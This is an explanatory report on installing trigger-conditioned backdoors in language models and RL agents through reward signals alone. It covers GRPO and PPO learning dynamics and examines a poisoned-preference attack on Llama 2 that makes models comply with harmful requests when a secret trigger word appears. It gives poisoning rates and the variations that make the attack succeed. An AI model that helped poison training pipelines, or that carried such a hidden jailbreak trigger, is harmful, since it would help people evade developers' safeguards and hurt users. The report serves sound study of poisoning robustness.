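# How hard it is to install a trigger-conditioned backdoor through reward signals alone

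## What a backdoor is and how reward training works

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behavior that the model shows only when a particular pattern appears in its input. The pattern is the trigger, and the behavior the attacker wants it to produce is the target behavior. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a simple case, in which a chat model refuses harmful requests unless the user adds a secret word to the end of the prompt. With the word added, the model complies with any request. Anyone who tests the model without knowing the word sees it behave normally.

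Attackers usually install a backdoor by adding prompts that contain the trigger to the training data, each paired with the response they want, so that the model learns to copy the pairing. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 100 to 250 such examples were enough to compromise a model, regardless of how much other data it trained on. The task is harder for an attacker who cannot write any responses and can only influence the scores that the model's own responses receive. This report covers whether such an attacker can install a backdoor at all, and how hard it is.

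The case is realistic because training by reward is now a standard late stage in building language models, and the people who shape the rewards are often not the people who write example responses. They may be crowdworkers who compare answers, or outside parties who publish problem sets or build simulated environments.

Backdoors also exist in agents that play games or control machines, where the input is an observation of the surroundings. *TooBadRL* (2025) defines a backdoor as hidden behavior that makes the agent take actions chosen by the attacker when its observations contain the trigger, while it otherwise performs its task normally. In the Atari experiments in *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), the trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch in a corner of the picture.

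The poisoning rate is the share of training items that the attacker has altered. Rando and Tramèr count comparisons between responses, Kiourti and colleagues count game states, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts training prompts, so their poisoning rates are not comparable. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behavior appears. A model that misbehaves all the time would also have a high rate, so a high rate alone does not prove a backdoor. Lai and colleagues therefore report the rate both with and without the trigger. The attack accounts only for the increase over the base rate, which is how often the model showed the target behavior under the trigger before the attack.

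### Copying a response and earning a score

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate responses supplied by the trainer. Training adjusts the model so that each token (a word or part of one) of the response becomes more probable after the prompt. The model doesn't need to have produced anything like that response before. Whoever writes the responses therefore has fairly direct control over what the model learns to do and, if the prompt contains a trigger, when it does it.

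In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on responses it generates itself. Each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A score measures how good a response was but doesn't show what a better one would have looked like, so it carries much less information than an example. For that reason, Rando and Tramèr expected this kind of training to be harder to poison than SFT. The attacker can choose the prompts but not the model's responses.

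### From a rollout to an update

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in a given situation. For an Atari agent, the situation is the picture on the screen and the actions are joystick moves. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that for a language model, the situation is the prompt, and practitioners usually treat the entire response as one action even though the model produces it token by token. One response, or one played episode, is called a rollout. Because the policy only sets probabilities, the same prompt can yield different rollouts, and trying different behaviors in this way is called exploration.

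The reward is a number given to a rollout or to a single action in it. The learner first converts this number into an advantage, which is how much better the rollout or action did than the learner's average in that situation. Kiourti and colleagues write the advantage as the total reward expected after taking the action, minus the average total reward expected from that situation. An attacker therefore needs a difference in reward between the target behavior and its alternatives. If every action earns a reward of 1 whenever the trigger is on the screen, every advantage shrinks to zero once the learner's average has caught up, and the agent learns nothing about which action to take.

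The simplest update rule, the policy gradient, then changes the model's parameters θ as follows:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the term beginning with ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases this probability. A is the advantage. The parameters move in that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of the move grows with the size of A. The rule applies only to actions that the policy took, so it cannot reinforce an action that never appears in a rollout, however large the reward would have been.

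The learner must also work out what a reward was for, a problem called credit assignment. A response of several hundred tokens may receive a single score, even though only a few of the tokens affected it. In a backdoor attack, the learner must also learn from rollouts with and without the trigger that the trigger, rather than any of the prompt's many other features, determines which behavior is rewarded.

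### Rewards from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known through its use in training ChatGPT. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations, which teaches the model to answer in a usable form. The model then writes two responses to each of many prompts, and human annotators pick the better one. Their choices train a second model, the reward model, to score a response to a given prompt, with chosen responses scoring higher than rejected ones. The gap between two scores usually determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to update the language model.

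For a long time that algorithm was usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO. It uses another learned model to estimate the average from which it measures advantages, and it stops reinforcing or discouraging an action once the action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion since the model generated the current batch of rollouts. RLHF adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximizes the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it began with, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty to keep the model from exploiting quirks of the reward model. It also discourages training from making a behavior common if the starting model rarely showed it, which is usually true of a target behavior.

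An annotator who wants to plant a backdoor can therefore influence the language model only indirectly. The annotator can teach the reward model to give harmful responses high scores when the trigger is present, by adding the trigger to prompts and picking the harmful response. Those scores don't affect the language model until it produces such responses during PPO.

### Rewards from a program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, usually has no reward model. A program checks the answer instead. For a mathematics problem it compares the final result with the known solution, and for a coding task it runs tests. A correct response typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. Developers use RLVR above all to train models that reason at length before answering, commonly with an algorithm named group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. GRPO does without PPO's learned estimate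 of the average. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and measures each against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and is right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. As Lambert explains, GRPO in its usual form gives every token in a response the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces everything in the two right responses, including habits that didn't contribute to the correct answer.

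An attacker can get the target behavior rewarded without changing the checking program, as long as the behavior reliably accompanies correct answers. Guo and colleagues built their poisoned prompts on this principle. Lai and colleagues also relied on it, using a model that had learned to forward questions to an outside server, which returned correct answers.

### What counts as reward alone

In a strictly reward-only attack, the attacker can place the trigger in some of the training inputs and influence the rewards that follow. The trigger has to appear in training because the model cannot learn to respond to a pattern it never encounters. The attacker may not supply a demonstration, meaning any example of the target behavior that reaches the learner. The weaker of the two attackers that Kiourti and colleagues define fits this description exactly, because it can alter the states and rewards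 that pass from the game to the agent, but not the agent's actions. Studies differ in how far the attacker may change the rewards. The experiments in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, keep every altered reward between the lowest and highest ordinary rewards observed so far.

Two cases are borderline. False preference labels count as influence on the reward, even though the annotator selects a specific harmful response, because only the reward model trains on that response and the language model has to generate its own. A prompt that asks for the target behavior is not a demonstration, because it contains a request but no example. Such a prompt can greatly raise the behavior's base rate, though, so two attacks that both meet the definition may differ widely in difficulty.

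Demonstrations can enter in several ways, and some are easy to overlook:

- The attacker may have poisoned an earlier SFT stage. Reward training of language models normally starts from a model that has gone through SFT, and triggered examples at that point can leave it showing the target behavior now and then. Lai and colleagues did this on purpose and kept the reward stage clean. Rando and Tramèr also left their poisoned data in the SFT stage, for simplicity, though they state that the attack works without it.
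- In a game, an attacker who controls the training loop can force actions. The agent picks a move, the attacker substitutes the target action, and the agent learns from the reward as if the choice had been its own. The stronger attacker of Kiourti and colleagues has this power.
- An attacker can let the agent play freely and rewrite the log of its actions afterwards. The learner updates from the log, so a false entry for the target action works much like a forced one, although nothing unusual happened in the game.
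- Examples can sit inside the prompt. Language models tend to continue patterns that they find there, so a worked example makes a similar response more likely without any change to the model's parameters. Guo and colleagues put worked examples into their poisoned prompts.
- Some preference training uses fixed responses. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, pursues the same goal as RLHF but skips both the separate reward model and the rollouts. It takes pairs of ready-made responses and widens the gap in probability between the chosen and the rejected one. A false label that would only bend the reward model in the PPO pipeline here trains the language model on the text of the target response.

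An attacker who has none of these routes faces two obstacles. The first is exploration, since reward can strengthen the target behavior only after it occurs in the model's own rollouts under the trigger. The second is incentive, since the reward must make that behavior the best choice when the trigger is present but not when it is absent. A demonstration helps with exploration but does not change how the behavior is rewarded. Lai and colleagues, whose model had already learned its target behavior from examples, point out that reward training would not have amplified the behavior if it did not affect reward, and would have suppressed it if it lowered reward.

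## Why reward cannot strengthen a behavior that never appears

A hypothetical example with numbers illustrates the exploration obstacle. On prompts that contain the trigger, an attacker gives a response a reward of 1 if it shows the target behavior and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO samples eight responses to each of these prompts.

If none of the eight responses shows the behavior, all the rewards equal the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward changes nothing in the model. If exactly one response shows it, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so that response gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) derives the general formula. With n successes in a group of G, a success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and a failure has an advantage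 of −√(n/(G − n)).

A lone success is therefore strongly reinforced, but successes may be rare. If the base rate is 0.2%, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − 0.998⁸, or about 1.6%, so roughly 16 groups in 1,000 provide a training signal. At a base rate of one in a million, the expected number of successes in 1,000 groups is 0.008, and the attacker would need about 125,000 groups to expect one.

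Groups without a signal are common in ordinary training too. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four responses while training a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. In 69% of the groups all four rewards were the same, and in 55% all four responses were wrong. Training with groups of four raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%, whereas accuracy reached 81.7% with groups of eight.

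"Nothing is learned" needs two qualifications. First, if training includes a drift penalty, the penalty still acts on a group with identical rewards, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out. Second, the advantage is zero because each response is measured against its own group. Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed reference, which gives every correct response an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. A group of failures then lowers the probability of its own responses, which leaves more for all others, and accuracy with groups of four rose to 73.8%. They prove that all-failure groups raise the chance of success on average. But the average push is proportional to how strongly the success probability responds to a small change in the parameters, and that response is usually tiny for a very rare behavior. A fixed reference therefore helps with problems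 the model occasionally solves but does little for a one-in-a-million behavior.

### How training time grows with rarity

A simple model of training gives a scaling law. Under the trigger, the policy makes a single choice: it shows the target behavior with probability p or does something else. One parameter z sets this probability, through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The target behavior earns Δ more than the alternative, the trigger appears in a share f of the training prompts, and the learning rate is η. Averaged over rollouts, the plain policy gradient changes z at the rate

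dz/dt = η f Δ p(1 − p)

The factor p is there because the policy has to choose the behavior before it can earn the reward. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so while p is small

dp/dt ≈ η f Δ p²

Starting from a base rate p₀, the solution is 1/p₀ − 1/p = η f Δ t. Once the behavior is common, the second term hardly matters, and the time it took is about

T ≈ 1/(η f Δ p₀)

Training time is therefore inversely proportional to the product of the share of triggered prompts and the base rate, so halving either one doubles the training time. Lowering the base rate from 0.2% to one in a million makes training take 2,000 times longer. Half of the training time passes before the base rate first doubles, and little change is visible from outside during that period.

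The law assumes two options, a parameter that affects only triggered prompts, plain gradient steps at a constant learning rate, no drift penalty, and batches large enough for results to stay close to their averages. The assumption about batch size is the first to fail. When successes are very rare, real training consists of long stretches without any and then an occasional jump, so two runs with the same settings can end differently.

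Learning can slow down much more when there is a third possible action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a three-action example in which the worst action starts at 94%. When the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy gets close to the optimum in about 100 updates. If the 5% and 1% are swapped, the policy first moves toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The second-best action is then rewarded more often, so its probability grows faster. As it does, the average reward rises and the best action's advantage shrinks. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe the same problem and note that the updates can at first lower the best action's probability. For a backdoor, the second-best action could be any response that earns nearly as much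 as the target behavior and that the model is already more likely to produce.

With eight responses per group and a low base rate, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the push from a rare success about three times stronger but doesn't change how the wait scales with p₀. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) notes that the division makes the advantage of a rare success grow as √((1 − p)/p). If groups were so large that they nearly always contained a success, the wait in the simple model would grow only as 1/√p₀. In groups of eight, however, a group with any success usually has exactly one. The advantage of that success is 2.65, compared with 0.875 without the division, but the share of such groups still falls in proportion to p₀. The division also removes Δ from the law, because multiplying all rewards by ten leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. In algorithms that keep the scale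 of the reward, a bigger reward shortens the wait, which is why limits on reward size matter in attacks on game-playing agents.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, come closest to testing the arithmetic. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. They edited the games to control how often a model would try the switch. Before each GRPO run, they computed the expected number of groups containing a successful switch. Across 400 runs, a model had a 50% chance of learning to switch when that number was about 35, a 10% chance when it was 10, and a 90% chance when it was 80.

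Learning depended on the number of groups rather than the number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs learned the switch when groups had four attempts, but only one of ten did when they had 256, since a second success in the same group adds little. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 rate learned it. The failed runs kept reinforcing the familiar tool, and the switch's already low probability fell by between a quarter and a half.

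If the threshold of 35 carried over to the example above, the attacker would need about 2,200 triggered groups at a base rate of 0.2% and more than four million at a base rate of one in a million. It probably doesn't carry over exactly, because it changed with the training settings. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the threshold by about half, even though the simple model predicts faster learning, possibly because the optimizer already rescales its steps, so a larger advantage doesn't produce a proportionally larger update.

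Theory also supports the dependence on the base rate. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that, for a simplified language model, the number of rewards a learner needs grows as one over the starting probability of the correct response, and that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the starting model does no better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. With 1,000 possible tokens at each of ten positions, there are 10³⁰ sequences to search. A reward after every token reduces the search to on the order of 10,000 tries, because the learner can find the right token at one position before moving to the next.

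### The best policy and the reachable one

A behavior can be the best choice under the reward and still be out of reach. With a drift penalty of strength β, there is an exact formula for the best policy. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, which requires the reward minus β times log(π/π₀) to be the same for every response. Here π is the best policy and π₀ the starting one. It follows that

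π(response) ∝ π₀(response) · exp(reward/β)

At the optimum, a reward gap of 1 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the target behavior by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A behavior with a base rate of 0.1% would rise to about 96%. But if the attacker has 100 triggered prompts and GRPO samples eight responses to each in a single pass, there is a 45% chance that the behavior never appears in the 800 responses. If it never appears, the reward never pushes the model toward it, even though the optimum is the same.

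The table compares the two obstacles at several base rates, with groups of eight, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1. The figures are calculated from the formulas above.

| Base rate under the trigger | Groups with a success, per 1,000 | Rate under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77 | 99.6% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 96% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.008 | 2% |

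In the last row, both exploration and incentive fail. Even unlimited sampling would leave the behavior at about 2%, because the drift penalty outweighs the reward. Halving β to 0.05 would raise that optimum to 99.8%, but it would not add any successes to the first groups that the model samples.

### Tying the behavior to the trigger

A model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that makes the target behavior more likely after a triggered prompt will usually make it somewhat more likely after other prompts too. The examples so far have left this out by treating triggered prompts as if the model handled them separately.

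Suppose, for illustration, that the score z for the target behavior is b on ordinary prompts and b + w on triggered ones. Rewarding the behavior under the trigger raises b and w by equal amounts. If reward on ordinary prompts does not depend on the behavior, its score there rises half as fast as under the trigger, and nothing brings it back down. The model then learns to misbehave on both kinds of prompt, though sooner on triggered ones. To produce a backdoor, training must also penalize the behavior on ordinary prompts, which lowers b without changing w.

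When the reward on triggered prompts outweighs the penalty on ordinary ones, the behavior first spreads to both. It declines on ordinary prompts after it has become nearly universal under the trigger, because the triggered prompts then stop raising b while the ordinary ones keep lowering it. When triggers are rare, the behavior can instead become rarer at first, even under the trigger. This happens if 2% of prompts carry the trigger and the penalty is as large as the reward, because the shared score b initially falls much faster than w rises. In that case, the penalty that makes the backdoor selective also makes exploration harder. A large model can probably separate the two kinds of prompt better than this two-parameter sketch, especially if the trigger is conspicuous.

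GRPO also complicates learning the trigger because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt. All eight responses in a group come from a prompt that either contains the trigger or doesn't, so no single group contains evidence that the trigger matters. The model can learn this only from the combined effect of many groups with and without the trigger.

The puzzle experiments contain no backdoor, but they show that reward training can spread a behavior to cases where the model never tried it, and can also widen the difference in behavior between two situations. In one run, the model never tried the switch on one of the nine rules under test, yet the probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. In other models, the right move depended on how often the familiar tool had failed, so the number of failures played a role like a trigger's. For a reliable tool,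 Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that reward training lowered the chance of switching after one failure, when switching is the wrong move, from 22% to 10%, and raised it after two failures, when switching is right, from 56% to 77%. These models already told the two situations apart before the training, whereas a model would not already respond differently to a newly chosen trigger.

Long responses make the signal even less specific, because the update also reinforces whatever else a successful response contained. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that GRPO's push on any feature of a response is proportional to its frequency among the group's successes minus its frequency among the failures. If the one success in a group of eight contains a stock phrase that also occurs in three of the seven failures, the target behavior gets a push of 1 and the phrase gets 1 − 3/7, or 0.57, although the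 phrase contributed nothing to the success. These accidental pushes average out over many groups that contain a success, but an attack on a rare behavior has few such groups.

In long episodes, an action's value may also depend on what the agent does afterwards. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of states in which the best action at one state keeps losing probability until the algorithm has made enough progress at a state further down the chain. An attacker can avoid most of this delay by altering the reward right after the target action, but not if they can affect only the final score of a long response.

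### Does reinforcement learning create behaviors or amplify them?

Since 2025, researchers who study reasoning models have debated a more general version of the exploration problem, which is whether reinforcement learning can build new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) set off much of the argument by showing that pass@1 rises during training with verifiable rewards while pass@256 falls. The trained model is right more often on a single try, but the set of problems it can solve at all gets smaller.

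*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that reward amplifies behaviors a model already produces. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they had started from. A problem counted as newly solved only if the starting model had completed eight answers and got all of them wrong, and Yang subtracted the problems lost by the same standard. On four sets of physics and mathematics problems, the net gain never exceeded 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and just 3.5% held up after resampling or a close reading. In a smaller training run, reward raised a problem's solve rate only after the model had sampled a first success on it.

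Abdulsalam and colleagues report contrary evidence. They trained a small model on chains of single symbol rewrites, then rewarded it only for ending on the right symbol. A length limit prevented it from solving the harder problems one rewrite at a time. At the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, but after GRPO the model solved problems at both levels within 16 tries. It had learned to merge several rewrites into one valid step. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of rising difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 tries, while its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024.

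The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the rewriting experiment, 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve with single rewrites, so the model had successes to learn from at the beginning. Merged steps started to spread only after about 5,000 iterations, and they never became established when the earlier training data contained few runs of consecutive simplifying rewrites. A model that fails a problem 1,024 times may also still have a small chance of solving it, because that many failures rule out only base rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The numerical example at the start of this section had a base rate of 0.2%. So reinforcement learning can reach behavior that the starting model almost never shows, if the behavior is built from parts the model does show and the intermediate stages also earn reward.

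Where no such path exists, developers supply one. Beliaev gave models the start of a correct solution to hard math problems, adjusted its length so that about half the attempts succeeded, and stopped providing it before training ended. With the same training compute, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way was more than twice as accurate as one trained with ordinary GRPO. An attacker who controls only the reward cannot use this method, because a partial solution is a demonstration.

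That attacker depends on what the model already does under the trigger. A model will almost never produce an arbitrary string of characters by chance, and a reward for the complete string alone does not reinforce partial progress. Compliance with harmful requests is a more promising target because safety training makes it rare without removing it. Guo and colleagues found that harmful responses appeared when they drew more samples from safety-trained models. Lai and colleagues used clean rewards to amplify a tool call, but the model already made that call some of the time because of poisoned examples.

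## Poisoned preference labels: backdooring Llama 2 through RLHF

The claim that RLHF resists backdoors comes from Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned the human preference data for chat models built on Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They wanted the trigger to make the models comply with harmful requests. Mislabeling 0.5% of the data was enough to mislead the reward model when the trigger was present, but the language model acquired the backdoor only when they mislabeled about 5%. They concluded that RLHF "might be inherently robust to small amounts of poisoned annotations". Their follow-up runs partly explain this tenfold gap. The main runs also contained examples of the target behavior, so they did not test whether reward signals alone could create the backdoor.

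### How the attack enters the pipeline

The attacker is an annotator who both writes prompts and picks the less harmful of two responses. Annotators worked this way at Anthropic in 2022, when Bai and colleagues collected the preference data the study uses. The attacker has no further influence once PPO begins.

Rando and Tramèr simulated such an annotator by editing Anthropic's harmlessness dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. In a random share of the comparisons, they appended the trigger word to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then followed the usual stages of RLHF, first fine-tuning Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the preferred responses from the edited data and a companion dataset on helpfulness. They built reward models from these SFT models, then ran PPO for one epoch, or one pass through the prompts.

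PPO reused the harmlessness prompts, with the trigger still attached to the poisoned ones. The attack depends on this reuse because if a developer ran PPO on a separate set of prompts, the language model would never produce a triggered rollout, even if the trigger completely reversed the reward model's rankings.

### Reversing the reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on about 2,200 new pairs of responses, with and without the trigger in the prompt. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the harmless response higher, so a successful attack lowers it on triggered pairs only.

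| Share of comparisons poisoned | 7B, ordinary pairs | 7B, triggered pairs | 13B, triggered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall at any poisoning rate, so a developer who tested the reward model without the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. On triggered pairs, most of the drop in accuracy came with the first 0.5% of poisoning. The 13B model did slightly better at 4% than at 3%, which suggests that differences of a few points between individual models are noise.

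If the trigger reversed every ranking of a reward model that is right about 74% of the time, accuracy on triggered pairs would fall to about 26%. Accuracy at a poisoning rate of 5% is close to that, so the reversal is almost complete. At 0.5%, the 7B model scores the harmful response higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. That is enough to remove the reward model's protection against harmful responses, but it rewards the language model only weakly and inconsistently for producing them.

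Accuracy also doesn't measure the gap between the two scores, which determines how strongly PPO favors one response over the other. Rando and Tramèr plotted this gap for each pair with and without the trigger. As the poisoning rate rose, the trigger increasingly reversed even the rankings that had the widest gaps without it. But they normalized the gaps, so the plots don't show how much extra reward a harmful response earned. Calculating how often the best policy would produce harmful responses requires both that number and the strength of the drift penalty.

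The choice of trigger mattered little at this stage. Six other strings, including a single symbol, random characters and a phrase describing the intended behavior, gave similar results.

### From the reward model to the language model

Rando and Tramèr tested the language models on 224 prompts, generating a response to each with and without the trigger. They then removed the trigger from the prompts so that it could not affect the scores, and scored the responses with a reward model trained on clean data.

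Without poisoning, PPO made the models substantially more harmless than SFT had, and adding the trigger to a prompt had no effect. The backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of about 5% in both the 7B and the 13B model and was stronger at 10%. In the paper's sample responses, both models still refused or dodged harmful requests containing the trigger at 1% and 4%, but complied with most of them at 5%.

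The threshold depends partly on how the model is tested. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the most probable next token, so a model that would comply in 30% of randomly sampled responses can look completely safe. The 5% figure is therefore closer to the poisoning rate at which harmful responses became the most likely ones than to the rate at which the trigger began to have any effect. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on preference data, found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the attack's effect, which also suggests a gradual increase rather than a sharp threshold.

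Rando and Tramèr also concluded that a language model's size does not affect its robustness. But they trained both the 7B and 13B models against 7B reward models, using the same prompts, which may partly explain why the thresholds were equal. A comparison of these two sizes is also weak evidence about much larger models.

On prompts without the trigger, the average harmlessness score stayed the same as poisoning increased. That score doesn't penalize evasive or empty answers, so it doesn't measure whether the models remained useful. In the sample responses, even the unpoisoned models often answered a harmful request with "Sorry, what?", and at a poisoning rate of 10%, models of both sizes often returned only an ellipsis.

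### Variations at a poisoning rate of 3%

One epoch of PPO did not install the backdoor in the 7B model at a 3% poisoning rate, so Rando and Tramèr used this rate to look for changes that would help the attack.

At a 3% poisoning rate, running PPO for a second epoch produced a backdoor, but it was weaker than the one produced by a single epoch at 5%. Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked at 3%, but that backdoor had limited effect on other kinds of harmful request.

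Rando and Tramèr also tried an attacker who knows which comparisons have the greatest difference in harmfulness and poisons only those. According to *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), this selection did not make the attack on PPO more efficient. Rando and Tramèr suspected that a model trained only to be harmless might learn to decline everything, so they also trained for helpfulness, but this made no difference to the backdoor.

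The table sets the results for the 7B language model beside the accuracy of the reward models behind them.

| Poisoned comparisons | Reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs | PPO epochs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, random | 38.2% | 1 | No backdoor |
| 3%, random | 38.2% | 2 | Backdoor, weaker than at 5% |
| 3%, most harmful | 29.0% | 1 | No gain over random choice |
| 3%, one topic | 30.2% | 1 | Backdoor, mainly on that topic |
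| 4%, random | 30.4% | 1 | No backdoor |
| 5%, random | 28.2% | 1 | Backdoor |

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with SFT alone, using poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the two rates at which the full attack works. The trigger did not lead to harmful responses on unseen prompts and topics. They infer that the reinforcement learning stage makes the backdoor universal, meaning that it works for any request.

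### Why the language model was harder to poison

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the reward model was the easier component to poison. This fits poorly with their suggestion that RLHF may resist poisoning because it already has to cope with annotators who often disagree. The reward model learns directly from the annotators' choices, so a tolerance for wrong labels should have protected it first. Honest disagreements are spread over many kinds of prompts and partly cancel out, whereas the attacker's labels all favor the same kind of response whenever the trigger is present.

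Pathmanathan and colleagues found evidence for this distinction in DPO, which trains the language model directly on the labeled pairs. Using the same Anthropic data, they produced harmful behavior with a trigger by flipping 4% to 5% of the labels at random. Without a trigger, they had to flip about half of the labels at random, or a quarter if they chose the pairs carefully, for a comparable effect. Errors tied to a trigger are therefore much more harmful to preference training than scattered errors. Noisy labels could still protect the language model indirectly by narrowing the gaps between scores, but Rando and Tramèr did not vary the amount of noise.

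Another explanation is that the attacker cannot choose the responses PPO trains on. In DPO, the attacker's label determines which text the language model learns to prefer. If control over responses were the main difficulty, random poisoning should therefore need far less data in DPO than in PPO. In the DPO experiments, it needed about the same amount. The comparison is imperfect, since Pathmanathan and colleagues trained for two to five epochs, updated only a small set of added parameters, and measured harmfulness differently.

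Control over responses did matter when it was used to select which pairs to poison. In DPO, selecting pairs with a score from a cleanly trained copy of the model cut the share that had to be poisoned to about 0.5%. Selecting the most harmful pairs had brought no such gain in PPO, probably because DPO trains the language model directly on the selected pairs, while PPO uses them only to train the reward model, which then scores other responses.

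That leaves the size of the reward and the amount of triggered training. A higher poisoning rate increases both, because it makes the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings and puts more triggered prompts into PPO. Rando and Tramèr mention both effects and expect the additional prompts to help exploration. Their main series of runs cannot separate the two effects, but the variations at 3% partly can.

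The second epoch is the most informative variation because it gave the language model more training without changing the reward model. Since the backdoor then appeared, the reward model at 3% poisoning must already have favored harmful responses when the trigger was present. The single-epoch run failed because the language model had not finished learning, which suggests that the obstacles were exploration and training time.

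The attack on the most harmful pairs also supports this conclusion. It reversed the reward model almost as fully at 3% as random poisoning did at 5%, but the number of triggered prompts stayed the same and the language model was no easier to poison. Similarly, the reward models at 4% and 5% differ by only about two points in accuracy, but the backdoor appeared only at 5%. However, this evidence concerns only rankings, and a reward model can rank two sets of pairs equally well while giving much larger score gaps in one of them.

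The success on a single topic is harder to interpret because any of three differences could have helped. Poisoning one topic concentrates the triggered prompts, so the language model has more chances to learn the behavior for similar requests and needs to generalize less. The reward model was also more fully reversed than under random poisoning at 3%, and Rando and Tramèr chose the most harmful conversations within the topic.

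Training time doesn't fully explain the backdoor's strength either. Two epochs at a 3% poisoning rate contain more triggered rollouts than one epoch at 5%, yet they produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen during training. The reward model at 3% was less fully reversed, so a weaker reward may be one reason.

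Another possible explanation is competition from ordinary prompts. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the other 97% of prompts train the model to refuse. In the two-parameter sketch above, this training initially makes the behavior rarer under the trigger as well. How far it falls depends on the proportion of triggered prompts, which a second epoch doesn't change. A similar fall during PPO would explain why the rate mattered more than the number. Checking this would require measuring triggered compliance throughout training, but Rando and Tramèr report results only for the finished models.

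The drift penalty may also have contributed. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO became easier to poison when they weakened its equivalent of the penalty. Rando and Tramèr adjusted the penalty to keep their models from producing useless text but did not report how its strength affected the backdoor.

### Poisoned examples in the SFT stage

Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned dataset for SFT, so each poisoned comparison served as a demonstration of the target behavior before PPO began.

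Even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, there were 212 such demonstrations, about as many as in the earlier attacks on SFT that Lai and colleagues cite. Those attacks often had narrower aims, such as making a model speak negatively about a particular subject. This may be why they worked with a similar number of examples, while SFT alone did not create a universal backdoor in Llama 2.

The demonstrations may have mattered even though SFT alone failed. Suppose they raised the rate of harmful responses under the trigger from 1% to 10%. Greedy decoding would still produce mostly refusals, because those would remain more likely. But PPO samples its responses, so harmful ones would come up and be rewarded ten times as often. The demonstrations may also have affected the reward model, since Rando and Tramèr built it from the SFT model.

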